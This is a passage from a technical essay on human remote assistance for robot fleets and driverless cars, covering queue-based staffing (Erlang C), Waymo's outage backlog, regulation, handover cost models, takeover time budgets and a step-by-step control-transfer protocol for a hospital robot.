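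Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the formula on 12 people who sent simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. In each eight-minute session, a participant controlled two, four, six or eight robots. Whenever a robot reached an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for examining a camera image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze at the end.

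People did best with four to six robots. With more than six, they collected no more objects than with six. They left more robots behind with six or eight than with two or four. They also became worse at choosing which robot to help next.

The formula was unreliable in this experiment, though not always too optimistic. Its estimate rose with the number of robots in the session used for the measurements, and only the sessions with six and eight robots gave estimates in the right range. People with two robots kept interrupting them to correct small detours, which shortened the measured neglect time, while people with eight left them alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze. When Crandall and Cummings added the robots' waiting time to the interaction time, the estimates became more consistent but were too low. So a company that measures neglect time in a pilot with two robots can't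 assume that the figure will hold for 300.

### Waiting for a free person

Call centres have the same staffing problem, and many use the Erlang C formula to solve it. Let a be the workload in full-time people, c the number of people on duty and s the average length of a case. The formula first calculates

B = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a).

The share of requests that have to wait is then

W = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B).

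The average wait is W × s / (c − a), and the share of requests that wait longer than a time t is W × e^(−(c−a)t/s).

For the 300 robots, a is 5 and s is 120 seconds. With seven people, B is 54.3 and the other terms add up to 113.1, so W is 54.3/167.4 = 0.324, or about 32 percent. The average wait is 0.324 × 120/(7 − 5), or about 19 seconds.

| People on duty | Share of their time on cases | Requests that wait | Average wait | Wait over 10 s | Wait over 1 min |
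|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | All, eventually | Grows without limit | – | – |
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 71 s | 54% | 36% |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 19 s | 27% | 12% |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 7 s | 13% | 4% |
| 9 | 56% | 8% | 2 s | 6% | 1% |

Adding a sixth and a seventh assistant shortens the average wait the most. The averages include robots that don't wait. With eight assistants, most requests reach someone immediately, but the robots that have to wait stand still for 40 seconds on average.

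The queue stays short because the eight people are without a case more than a third of the time, though a manager may object to that much free time. Crandall and Cummings added the wait to the fan-out formula, but the formula still can't be used to work out how much free time the team needs. With the 7-second wait that eight people achieve, it gives 58 robots per person, or 5.2 people, and a team that small could not keep the wait near 7 seconds.

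*Reverse to Advance* estimates that one person supporting ten robots on the test-tube task would be busy 31 percent of the time on average, but warns that this figure doesn't show how many alerts could occur at once or how long a robot could wait. If requests came at random, more than a quarter would arrive while the person was helping another robot.

People who have other duties may take longer to respond. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) describes a simulated hospital where robots need help from staff who also carry deliveries. On the roster the researchers chose before comparing robots, staff were busy only 47 percent of the time, but with two robots, requests for support still waited an average of 1.86 minutes under one method of assigning deliveries and 2.80 minutes under another. Under the first method, adding the robots raised the share of late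 deliveries by 0.37 percentage points. The researchers attribute this increase to the need for human support and to queues, and rule out a lack of battery power.

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, case lengths follow a particular random pattern (many short cases and a few long ones), anyone can take any case, and every robot waits until somebody answers. The last assumption doesn't hold for Waymo's cars, most of which resolve their own question before a person replies. Such requests may take up little or no staff time.

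The average wait of 7 seconds assumes that any of the eight people can take any request. If the company split them into two rooms of four, each with half the robots, the average would rise to 26 seconds, because one room could have a queue while somebody in the other had nothing to do. Waymo avoids this by assigning requests from a shared pool and moving work to another centre if one fails. But it requires a separate certificate for each type of request, which divides the pool again. To estimate how long a difficult request will wait, a designer should count only the people allowed to answer it.

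### When many robots ask at once

Robots that share a problem tend to request help at the same time. For example, a fire alarm may close the doors in every corridor, or a software update may make the whole fleet mistake polished floors for water. If the 300 robots ask four times as often as usual, they send 600 requests an hour. Eight people can handle 240, so the backlog grows by 360 an hour, or 6 a minute.

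After the ten-minute disturbance, 60 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach a person. Even if requests then return to their normal rate, the team can clear only 90 more an hour than it receives, so it needs another 40 minutes to catch up, which brings the total disruption to 50 minutes.

Waymo's cars had this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A power failure that at one point affected 130,000 customers switched off traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

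Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. The power failure caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to congestion on already overcrowded streets. Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, partly to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles.

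The post does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so readers cannot tell how far the requests exceeded the team's capacity. It attributes the gridlock mainly to the power failure and the disabled lights. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the scale of the disruption was concerning.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller power failures. A rule that takes up a few seconds of one person's time when a single light fails can overload a team when a third of the city loses power. Testing one car at a time would not have revealed this, because each request was reasonable on its own.

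Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power failures, so that they could cross intersections where the traffic lights were out more decisively and send fewer requests. Hiring more people instead would have been expensive. In the hospital example, a fourfold rise in requests would take more than 20 people to handle, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

A control room can also reduce how many robots might request help. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, transfers cases to another centre or makes fewer cars available. The hospital could hold robots at their charging stations when the queue exceeds a set length. This works only if it starts early, because robots already in the corridors can still send requests.

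Another option is to let robots decide whether to join the queue. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) proposes this because a queue can grow indefinitely if every robot stays in it until a person responds. A hospital robot that finds 20 others ahead of it could take a longer route instead, but it should still join the queue if its request concerns a possible injury.

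Queue order matters most when the queue is long. First come, first served can leave a robot blocking a fire exit behind 20 others waiting beside a wall. Serving the shortest cases first reduces the average wait but can leave a difficult case until last. Olsen and Goodrich discuss software that ranks robots by how much attention they seem to need, and how it can fail. If the ranking depends on lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list even though nobody can help it remotely. The software therefore needs a way to pass such a robot to a technician and remove it from the queue.

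A single robot can also create a surge of tasks. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies look-ahead assistance, in which a car that predicts difficulty sends its current state to the control room. Software there simulates several possible futures, and a different person decides what the car should do in each, so that an answer is ready before the car needs it. Each request therefore produces a batch of tasks, and larger batches cover more of the possible futures. Daw and colleagues calculate staffing from the probability that the tasks exceed the team's capacity. They conclude that a remote centre would still be substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

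### What the companies' staffing figures reveal

In its letter of 17 February 2026, Waymo says that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time. About half are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. They support more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 per assistant, although not all the cars are on the road at once.

This ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour on average. If the assistants spent half their time on cases and each case took 20 seconds, 70 people could handle one request for every 4 miles of driving. If each case took 2 minutes instead, they could handle one for every 23 miles. Some of the 70 also deal with collisions and the police, which would lower both estimates of the request rate.

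All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote assistants receive requests, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, partly because the cars resolve most requests by themselves. The request rate is still as important as the number of staff for judging a control room, because the two together determine the wait for a response.

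The request rate and the types of request change as the software improves. Waymo says its cars now ask less often per mile. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. If easy questions disappear first, the remaining cases may take longer on average, and the workload may then fall less than the number of requests, or not at all. A company should therefore measure case length again after each major software change.

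A company also has to employ more people than the number given by the queue calculation. At May Mobility, a typical working day lasts from 9:45 to 18:00, with 80 minutes of breaks, which leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work. On that schedule, a control room needs ten people at work to keep eight at their desks. It would have to employ at least 39 people, each working five such days a week, to keep eight desks occupied day and night, before allowing for holidays or illness. If the company counts people on a break as available, it may think it has eight assistants when it has six or seven, and the average wait will be between 19 and 71 seconds instead of 7.

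### What the rules require of remote staff

No US federal standard sets a maximum delay for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which reports that the companies have in effect chosen their own limits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can still impose conditions on a single company. Zoox says its NHTSA exemption expressly allows remote guidance and includes training and reporting requirements.

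California regulates the training of remote staff. Zoox says it trains and monitors its assistants in accordance with section 227.38(f) of the state's rules for driverless vehicles. Nuro says the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits.

Companies have discretion over which driving licence their remote assistants need. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need a local licence, and the company trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. The other six companies require a US licence, although Motional makes exceptions for a few people who cannot get one because of a disability. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers Waymo's policy a safety risk. Although a licence shows that someone has learned road rules, it does not show how quickly they can understand a scene through a car's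 cameras.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium also published a voluntary industry guideline in 2023. According to Aurora, it limits remote assistants to giving information and advice, and covers their training and how they respond to requests. Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance against this guideline in 2025. The audit included a several-day visit to a control room and checked that staff were assisting the cars, not driving them.

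A company that operates in Europe also has to check rules such as Germany's ordinance on remote driving and EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. Since all these rules concern road vehicles, the hospital has to set its own limits for its robot. It could require, for example, that 95 percent of requests reach an assistant within 30 seconds. Even at the normal request rate, it would need nine assistants to meet that target, because with eight, about 8 percent of requests would wait longer than 30 seconds.

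## Deciding when to ask for help and how much time to allow

The hospital could shorten its assistants' queue by having the robots send fewer requests, but a robot that never asks for help may stay stuck behind a forgotten trolley all afternoon. The designer has to decide which problems are worth a person's time and make sure the robot asks early enough for somebody to respond.

### Whether a request is worth its cost

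Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, treat the transfer of control as a comparison of costs. A person and an autonomous controller share one goal and take turns controlling the same machine. At each time step, either of them can act to change who is in control. While the software has control, the model allows three sensible choices:

- **Waiting:** nobody acts, and the software keeps control.
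- **Override:** the person tries to take control without a request. The attempt costs h, mainly the effort of switching attention, and succeeds with probability p.
- **Agreed handover:** the software sends a request and the person takes control. This always works, but costs a, the software's own switching cost, on top of h.

Let D be the future cost that human control would save. Waiting saves nothing. An override saves D with probability p, and an agreed handover saves D for certain. Compared with waiting, the costs are therefore:

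| Choice | Cost compared with waiting |
|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 |
| Override | h − p × D |
| Agreed handover | h + a − D |

An override is better than waiting if D exceeds h/p, and an agreed handover is better than waiting if D exceeds h + a. An agreed handover is better than an override if D exceeds a/(1 − p).

Suppose interrupting a nurse loses the hospital 2 minutes (h = 2), preparing the robot for a handover loses 1 minute (a = 1), and four out of five override attempts succeed (p = 0.8). The three thresholds are then 2.5, 3 and 5 minutes of lost time.

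| Time saved by human control (D) | Override | Agreed handover | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | +0.4 | +1.0 | Waiting |
| 4 min | −1.2 | −1.0 | Override |
| 6 min | −2.8 | −3.0 | Agreed handover |

An override avoids the extra minute the robot takes to switch, but it fails one time in five. That risk is acceptable when the nurse can save only 4 minutes, but at 6 minutes it is worth taking the extra minute to be certain.

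An override can be the best choice only if p is greater than h/(h + a), which is two-thirds in this example. In most hospital corridors p will be close to zero, because nobody is watching the robot. The robot should then send a request if human control would save more than h + a, or 3 minutes. The designer could estimate the saving from the robot's records. If parked beds usually move within two minutes, the robot should wait, but it should ask for help with a cleaner's hose that may lie across the corridor for an hour.

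### A gap in the published rule

Under the rule in Banik and Hovakimyan's *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the software keeps control while D is below h/p, the person overrides while D is between h/p and a/(1 − p), and the two agree on a handover otherwise. This rule fails in the case that matters most for this robot. The proof in *Flip-Team* compares waiting with an override, and an override with an agreed handover, but it never compares waiting with an agreed handover.

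With h = 2, a = 1 and p = 0.5, the robot waits under this rule until D reaches 4. That is correct at D = 2.5, where an agreed handover would be 0.5 minutes worse than waiting. At D = 3.5, the handover would be 0.5 minutes better, but the robot still waits. The range of D over which the rule is wrong widens as p falls. With p = 0.05, the robot would wait until a person could save 40 minutes, although a request is worthwhile from 3 minutes. A designer can avoid the problem by calculating all three costs and choosing the lowest.

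The two papers also define p differently. In *Flip-Team* it is the chance that an override succeeds once the person attempts it. In the other paper it is the likelihood that the person intervenes at all, which Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating by counting how often people do. These values can differ greatly, since a nurse may intervene on one occasion in fifty and succeed every time. If the switching cost applies only when she intervenes, an override is worthwhile whenever D exceeds h, however rarely she attempts one. The hospital should therefore record attempts and successes separately.

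The only evidence for the rule so far comes from simulations. In one, a drone had three seconds to descend towards a set height, and a second automatic controller, which made faster corrections, stood in for the human. Over 1,000 simulated flights, the rule produced an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated human flew throughout and 45.6 when the software did. These are reductions of 6 and 11 percent, although the paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47 percent. Switching to the human whenever the error passed a fixed threshold was the worst strategy, with an average cost of 55.3. In a lane-keeping simulation in *Flip-Team*, the rule's worst-case cost was only about 1 percent below that of leaving the human in control throughout. Since the rule minimises the same cost that the simulations measure, these results provide little evidence about whether real nurses would benefit.

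The model also leaves out the response delay. Control passes at the next time step, a tenth of a second later in these simulations, whereas a nurse needs several seconds just to reach the joystick. The designer should therefore estimate how much human control will save from the moment the nurse takes over. Requests never go unanswered in the model, because the person and the software always choose the best combination together. A nurse with a patient to look after may not share the robot's priorities. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) introduces a variant for people and machines whose goals differ.

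Comparing average losses is suitable for delays but not for injuries, because a small chance of hitting a patient could barely change an average made up mostly of saved minutes. If the robot can no longer continue safely, it has to stop, however disruptive the request for help is, and only the timing of the request is left to decide.

### The time budgets that researchers have tested

Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into two parts:

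time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

The designer has to choose the buffer before knowing how long the person will take. If the robot allows 9 seconds, an expected 4 plus a buffer of 5, and the nurse needs 7, only 2 seconds remain when she first moves the joystick.

Liang and colleagues compare 11 driving experiments, in which researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The table shows seven of these experiments, by Gold, Mok, Melcher, Wan and Wu, Huang and Pitts, Shahini, and another researcher named Wu, most of them working with colleagues.

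| Experiment | Speed | Budgets tested | Mean takeover time | Recommended budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 2013 | 120 km/h | 5, 7 s | 2.10, 2.89 s | At least 7 s |
| Mok, 2015 | 72 km/h | 2, 5, 8 s | – | 5 s |
| Melcher, 2015 | 100 km/h | 10 s | 3.5 s (median) | 10 s |
| Wan and Wu, 2018 | – | 3, 6, 10, 15, 30, 60 s | About 2–3 s | 10 s |
| Huang and Pitts, 2022 | 97 km/h | 4, 7 s | 1.75, 1.79 s | 7 s |
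| Shahini, 2023 | 64 km/h | 5, 8, 10 s | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 s | At least 8 s |
| Wu, 2024 | 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11, 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 s | 15 s |

The recommendations partly reflect what the researchers chose to test. In 8 of the 11 experiments, they recommended the longest time budget they tried or a longer one. A team that compares only 4 and 7 seconds cannot find out whether 10 would be better. The researchers also had different aims. Wan and Wu wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, while other teams gave more weight to comfort.

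In Gold's experiment, the mean takeover time rose from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds when the time budget rose from 5 to 7 seconds. Drivers used about 0.8 of the 2 extra seconds before their first input, which left them 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre. Many later experiments adopted 7 seconds as their standard budget, although Gold and colleagues had found that drivers given that much time still understood the situation poorly.

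Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from the recommended budgets in ten of the experiments and found a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds, more than twice the mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The buffers range from 3.9 to 11.9 seconds, and the mean falls to 5.3 without the longest, which comes from Wu's experiment. A six-second buffer is a reasonable starting point for a car, but it is an average drawn from recommendations that teams based on different criteria.

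A simulator experiment seems to support a similar figure. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) had 57 drivers take over nine times each at 100 km/h, with a crash blocking the lane 7 seconds ahead. The traffic and the difficulty of a memory task the drivers did before the request varied. Drivers who had 5 or 6 seconds left after taking control were the most satisfied, felt the least at risk and braked most gently.

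However, every driver had the same 7 seconds, so only those who took over within about 2 seconds could have 5 or more left. They may have done better because they were quicker or because the traffic was light. Giving a slow driver a longer buffer might therefore not produce the same result. Li and colleagues did vary the buffer, between 3 and 6 seconds, and drivers liked 4 seconds best.

Liang and colleagues also split the buffer into the time a driver needs to brake or change lane and the time left over. Drivers with more leftover time braked more gently, but the extra time had no significant effect on the other five measures, including satisfaction and perceived risk. A designer should therefore make sure the buffer covers the manoeuvre before adding time for comfort. The nurse in the earlier example needed 4.5 seconds from her first input to stable control, which uses most of a 6-second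 buffer.

### When a request comes too early

A longer budget is not always better. Huang and Pitts warn that a driver who receives a request while the road ahead looks clear may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues cite research on two-stage warnings in which drivers preferred an interval of 7 seconds between the warnings. With 9 seconds, they paid more attention to what they had been doing before.

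Liang and colleagues propose that takeover quality improves as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, then slowly declines as drivers lose time and patience. They present this as a hypothesis for future experiments. The best budget probably depends on the person and on what counts as a good takeover. Older drivers in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Speed also matters, because a slower car takes longer to reach the same obstacle. Tanshi and Söffker, whom Liang and colleagues cite, found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Designers therefore cannot have the car request help at the same distance from an obstacle at every speed.

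Another drawback of an early request from the hospital robot is that the problem may clear up without a nurse's help. Suppose the robot sees a bed blocking the corridor 30 m ahead and calls a nurse at once. If a porter moves the bed ten seconds later, the nurse has made an unnecessary trip and may respond more slowly to the next request. The robot could instead give a quiet first signal that needs no action, then send a request only if the bed is still there when a nurse would have to set off to arrive in time.

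### Planning for slow responses

Response times are right-skewed, so the average is a poor basis for a time budget. Suppose tests on the ward show that half the nurses respond within 8 seconds and 95 percent within 25. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, their logarithms form a bell curve with a standard deviation of

ln(25/8) / 1.645 = 0.69.

The mean is then 10.2 seconds. A time budget equal to the mean would be too short for 36 percent of requests, while a budget equal to the 95th percentile, 25 seconds, would be too short for only 5 percent.

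How much time the robot can offer depends on how far ahead it can see. Suppose it detects an obstacle 12 m away and sends a request immediately. On the monitor's cautious assumptions, it needs 1.14 m to stop from 1.2 m/s, so it must brake after

(12 − 1.14) / 1.2 = 9.05 seconds.

With a lognormal distribution, 57 percent of the answers arrive in time, because the time limit is ln(9.05/8)/0.69, or about 0.18, standard deviations above the median on a log scale. Driving more slowly gives people longer to respond and shortens the stopping distance.

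| Speed after the request | Time until the robot must brake | Answers that arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | 9.05 s | 57% |
| 0.8 m/s | 14.3 s | 80% |
| 0.5 m/s | 23.5 s | 94% |

To offer the full 25 seconds at 1.2 m/s, the robot would have to see 31 m ahead, which is impossible in a corridor with corners. It can sometimes send a request before it sees the obstacle, for example if another robot has already reported the hose.

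Slowing down does not make the nurse answer sooner. If she answers after 8 seconds, a robot that kept its speed has covered 9.6 m, while one that slowed to 0.5 m/s has covered 4 m. On a clear floor where the robot may stop, it is usually better for it to keep its normal speed, brake in time and wait near the obstacle. Slowing down is worthwhile where a stop would cause trouble, such as in front of a fire door, or where the nurse has to take over while the robot is moving.

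The share of timely answers also affects whether a request is worth sending. If a late answer is useless but still interrupts the nurse, the saving D must exceed (h + a) divided by the share of answers that arrive in time. With h + a = 3 minutes, this threshold is about 5.3 minutes at 1.2 m/s and 3.2 minutes at 0.5 m/s. If the nurse can still help after the robot has stopped, the threshold at 1.2 m/s is lower than 5.3 minutes.

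The 6-second buffer from the driving experiments also partly covers slow drivers. In the experiment on young drivers who were reading, the mean takeover time was 3.61 seconds, so the buffer gives a budget of 9.61 seconds. By the lognormal estimate, 99 percent of them would make their first input within that time, although the slowest of these would have no time left for the manoeuvre. The same buffer is too short for the nurses, because their response times are more spread out. It gives them 16.2 seconds, and only about 85 percent would respond in time.

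A designer who starts from a high percentile should not add the full 6 seconds, because both allow for slow people. It is clearer to add the time the person needs after the first input, which was 4.5 seconds for the nurse. The right percentile depends on what happens when the answer is late. If the robot sends ten requests a day, planning for the 95th percentile leaves one late answer every two days on average. That rate is a nuisance in an open corridor but too high if each late answer blocks a lift.

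### Adapting the budget to the person

A fixed budget gives the same time to a driver who is watching the road and to one who is holding a tablet. An adaptive budget starts from a prediction of how long this driver will take in this situation. After each takeover, Liang and colleagues asked the 57 drivers how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than 7 seconds, and the slower ones wanted a longer budget. The extra time they wanted after taking control varied little, which led to a simple rule:

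- If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, add a buffer of 6.35 seconds.
- If it is longer, add 5.30 seconds.

At the boundary, the rule gives a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A straight line fitted to the drivers' preferences in the same study, 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time, avoids this jump.

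The adaptive rule matched the drivers' stated preferences better than the fixed 7 seconds, with an average error 13 percent lower. This is weak evidence for adapting the budget because the rule came from the same experiment. Most drivers had also asked for more time, so a fixed budget of 9 seconds might also have done better than 7. None of the drivers experienced an adaptive budget, so nobody knows whether it would have improved their driving.

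Adaptive budgets also require good predictions of takeover time. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, trained a model on the mean takeover times from the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected. The model combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It performed best with seven inputs: the urgency, the time budget, the driver's age, whether the driver held a device, whether the request was visual, the quality of the simulator and the presence of other road users.

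The model's root-mean-square error was 0.81 seconds, compared with 0.89 for ordinary linear regression, and it explained about 57 percent of the variation. The error was 0.27 seconds when Ayoub and colleagues used only conditions with mean takeover times of up to 2 seconds, and it grew as they included slower ones. Only 11 of the 519 means were longer than 6 seconds, and the team had left out the longest, 19.79 seconds, as an outlier, so the model has little data about the drivers who most need extra time.

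The model also predicts the average of a group, whereas a car has to wait for one particular driver. Take again the young drivers who were reading, whose individual times had a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If the prediction of their mean is typically off by 0.81 seconds and the two errors are independent, the total uncertainty for one driver is

√(0.81² + 1.79²) = 1.96 seconds.

Even a perfect prediction of the mean would reduce this only to 1.79. A better model of groups would therefore help little, so the car needs information about the individual driver. According to Liang and colleagues, steering and pedal sensors are well tested for this purpose, while gaze-tracking cameras and wearable heart-rate sensors are less well tested.

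The predicted takeover time also depends partly on the time budget it is used to set. Ayoub and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which each additional second of budget lengthened the takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Suppose a driver takes 3 seconds with a 7-second budget, and the designer wants a 6-second buffer after the takeover. Adding the two gives a budget of 9 seconds, but if each extra second of budget adds 0.25 seconds, the driver now takes 3.5 seconds and the buffer shrinks to 5.5. The designer needs a budget of about 9.7 seconds to keep the 6-second buffer.

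The hospital robot can record how long requests take at different hours and in different places. If the 95th percentile is 25 seconds by day and 90 seconds at night, the robot can allow more time at night without knowing anything about the individual nurse. It cannot monitor a nurse's gaze or heart rate, and staff would probably object if it did. When the robot has too few records for a ward, it should use the longer figure.

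### The response deadline on autonomous ships

Ship designers must allow for much longer response times because the person in charge may be asleep. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) compares two times for each situation. The maximum response time is the longest an operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself. The operator may leave the controls only if the deadline is longer than the maximum response time.

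Suggested times are roughly 20 minutes for a crew that has to wake up and come to the bridge, and 1 minute for someone awake but busy with another task. The actual times depend on the ship's procedures. A merchant ship can often tolerate such delays because it moves slowly and has room to manoeuvre. Staffing needs can also change during a voyage, from an empty bridge on a calm night to a full crew in port.

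The comparison works only if the automation can calculate its deadline. Rødseth and colleagues separate this case from automation that can keep control for a while but cannot calculate how long. In the second case, operators have to judge for themselves whether they can leave the controls, and the system cannot guarantee any warning time. A robot has the same limitation if it detects obstacles reliably but detects a failing wheel only when the wheel locks, because its time budget for obstacles does not apply to the wheel.

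The ship approach also assumes that response time has a maximum. In the lognormal example, 1 nurse in 100 takes more than 40 seconds, and the distribution has no maximum. A ship can enforce a limit by keeping an officer on watch. The hospital could do something similar for the few places where a stop would be harmful. For example, the robot could ask a nurse to stand by before it enters a lift, and drive in only after she presses a button to confirm. Most of the delay then occurs while the robot is in the corridor, where it can wait.

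## Making the request and transferring control

A nurse who hears the robot's tone knows only that it needs something. If she has to study the corridor to find out what, she uses up part of the time budget, so the request should include what the robot needs.

### What a request should contain

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what a handover should communicate: the current state, the hazard, the task, the system's limitations, the actions available to the person and the time left to respond. The designer should add what the robot will do if nobody answers. A nurse who is helping a patient can then judge whether the robot can wait. For the hose in the corridor, the display could read:

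| Part of the request | Text on the display |
|---|---|
| What the robot cannot do | No safe path found |
| Hazard | Object on floor, possibly a hose, 6 m ahead |
| Task and state | Carrying glass vials, arm locked |
| Time left | Stops in 5 seconds (counting down) |
| If nobody answers | Will wait in front of the object |
| Available actions | Move the object, or steer with the joystick |

The word "possibly" matters because the object might be a drip line attached to a patient, and a nurse who read only "hose" might drive the robot over it. The list of actions can also make a handover unnecessary, since she may be able to pick up the hose and let the robot continue by itself.

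Six lines are too much to read while hurrying down a corridor, so the robot could say "Object on the floor, please move it or steer" and leave the rest on the display. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, also warn against overloading the person. They propose software that simulates a car's planned actions to find situations the car cannot handle. The system can then explain the problem before the alarm sounds or choose another plan. They planned a driving study to compare a beep alone with an early request, a later explanation, and both. The paper reports no results from it, so it doesn't show that explanations help.

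### Why people need a prompt

A designer might prefer to let an attentive person decide when to step in. Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, using a conversation robot that appears as an animated character on a screen. The character listens to somebody talk, for example about a holiday, and gives short replies. A remote operator follows the conversation and can click a microphone button to speak through the character.

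In the pilot tests, operators had to step in when they felt the conversation was failing. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and users rated the system no better than the fully automatic version. Kawai and colleagues suggest that the operators were unfamiliar with the situation, felt it was rude to interrupt, or could not tell when to take over.

The team then added a prompt for the operator to take over, with the reason. It appears, for example, when the user has been silent for more than four seconds or the character has given three stock replies in a row. In the main experiment, 60 students, split into three groups of 20, each talked to the character for eight minutes. One group had a human operator throughout, one had only the software, and one had the software with a prompted operator.

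Students rated the human operator highest on all five measures. The prompted system had a higher average than the software alone on all five, but the difference was statistically significant only for empathy and interest. The operator stepped in a median of 4.5 times per session and spoke for about three seconds each time.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, because no group had an operator who could step in freely. The same person also operated the prompted system in every session and knew the purpose of the study. The pilot result is more useful for the hospital, because those operators only had to follow the conversation and many still failed to act. The robot therefore cannot rely on a busy nurse to notice that it needs her. She must still be able to take over without a prompt, because she may see a hazard that the robot has missed.

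### Seven steps from request to release

In the design below, when the nurse decides to steer, the software keeps command of the wheels until her first valid command arrives. The arbiter then switches control to her within one control cycle, so exactly one source always commands the wheels. The software holds the tray throughout, and the monitor and the stop button can stop the base at any step.

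| Step | What happens | Who commands the wheels | If the message gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The robot signals and shows its message | Software | The robot repeats it, but still brakes on time |
| Acknowledgement | The nurse presses a flashing button | Software | The tone continues, and she presses again |
| Readiness check | The arbiter checks her grip, the joystick's position and its link | Software | The arbiter grants nothing |
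| Grant | The arbiter reserves the wheels for the joystick and sends it a number | Software | The joystick has no valid number, so the arbiter rejects its commands and sends the number again |
| First valid command | She moves the joystick, which attaches the number | Nurse, from this cycle on | The software keeps control until the next joystick message arrives |
| Confirmation | The arbiter tells the nurse and the software who is in control | Nurse | Her display is out of date, so the arbiter repeats the message |
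| Release | The software stops its wheel controller and reports this | Nurse | The arbiter keeps rejecting the software's old commands |

If the robot has already stopped, "command" in the first four steps means that the software keeps the parking brake on.

An operator who acknowledges the request has noticed it but may not be ready to take control, so the robot must not postpone braking because of the acknowledgement. The readiness check is stronger evidence, but a grip sensor can't measure whether she has understood the problem. A stationary robot has time to ask her which side of the hose she intends to pass. If she chooses the side where the scanner detects a wall, the arbiter can delay the transfer and show her the map.

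The software releases the wheels last for two reasons. If it released them on a moving robot before the nurse's first command, nobody would be steering until that command arrived. If the software has crashed, it cannot release anything, so the arbiter must be able to complete the switch without it. Extra confirmations cannot remove all doubt about who is in control, because the last message can always get lost, so the arbiter's own record must determine this.

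### The standby state in HELP

A robot can also wait in a neutral state between two commanders. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots that are learning to handle objects. A floor operator walks among the robots and can send any of them into "takeover" with a small wireless keyboard. A teleoperator sits elsewhere with a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot that needs help. A model trained on the floor operator's past decisions can also trigger a takeover.

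The learned software sends each robot its movements in batches. When a takeover signal arrives, the robot's computer deletes the rest of the batch and enters standby. It switches to human control only when the headset's data stream is active. A separate reset state locks the robot so the floor operator can safely rearrange the objects in front of it.

In standby, the robot no longer follows software that somebody has judged to be failing, and it doesn't yet depend on a person who may not be ready. This suits a robot arm that can hold still. The hospital robot's base may be moving when the signal arrives, so its standby has to include braking. An active data stream is also weaker evidence that the person is ready than a grip on the joystick because, like a heartbeat, it shows only that the device is working.

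The published rule for changing states returns the robot to the software's control whenever the software sends a new movement command, whatever state the robot is in. As written, the rule could let a late command end the standby or take the robot away from the teleoperator. The actual program may prevent this with another check. A designer who adopts the rule should add a check that blocks the software's commands until the person has returned control.

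### Discarding old commands

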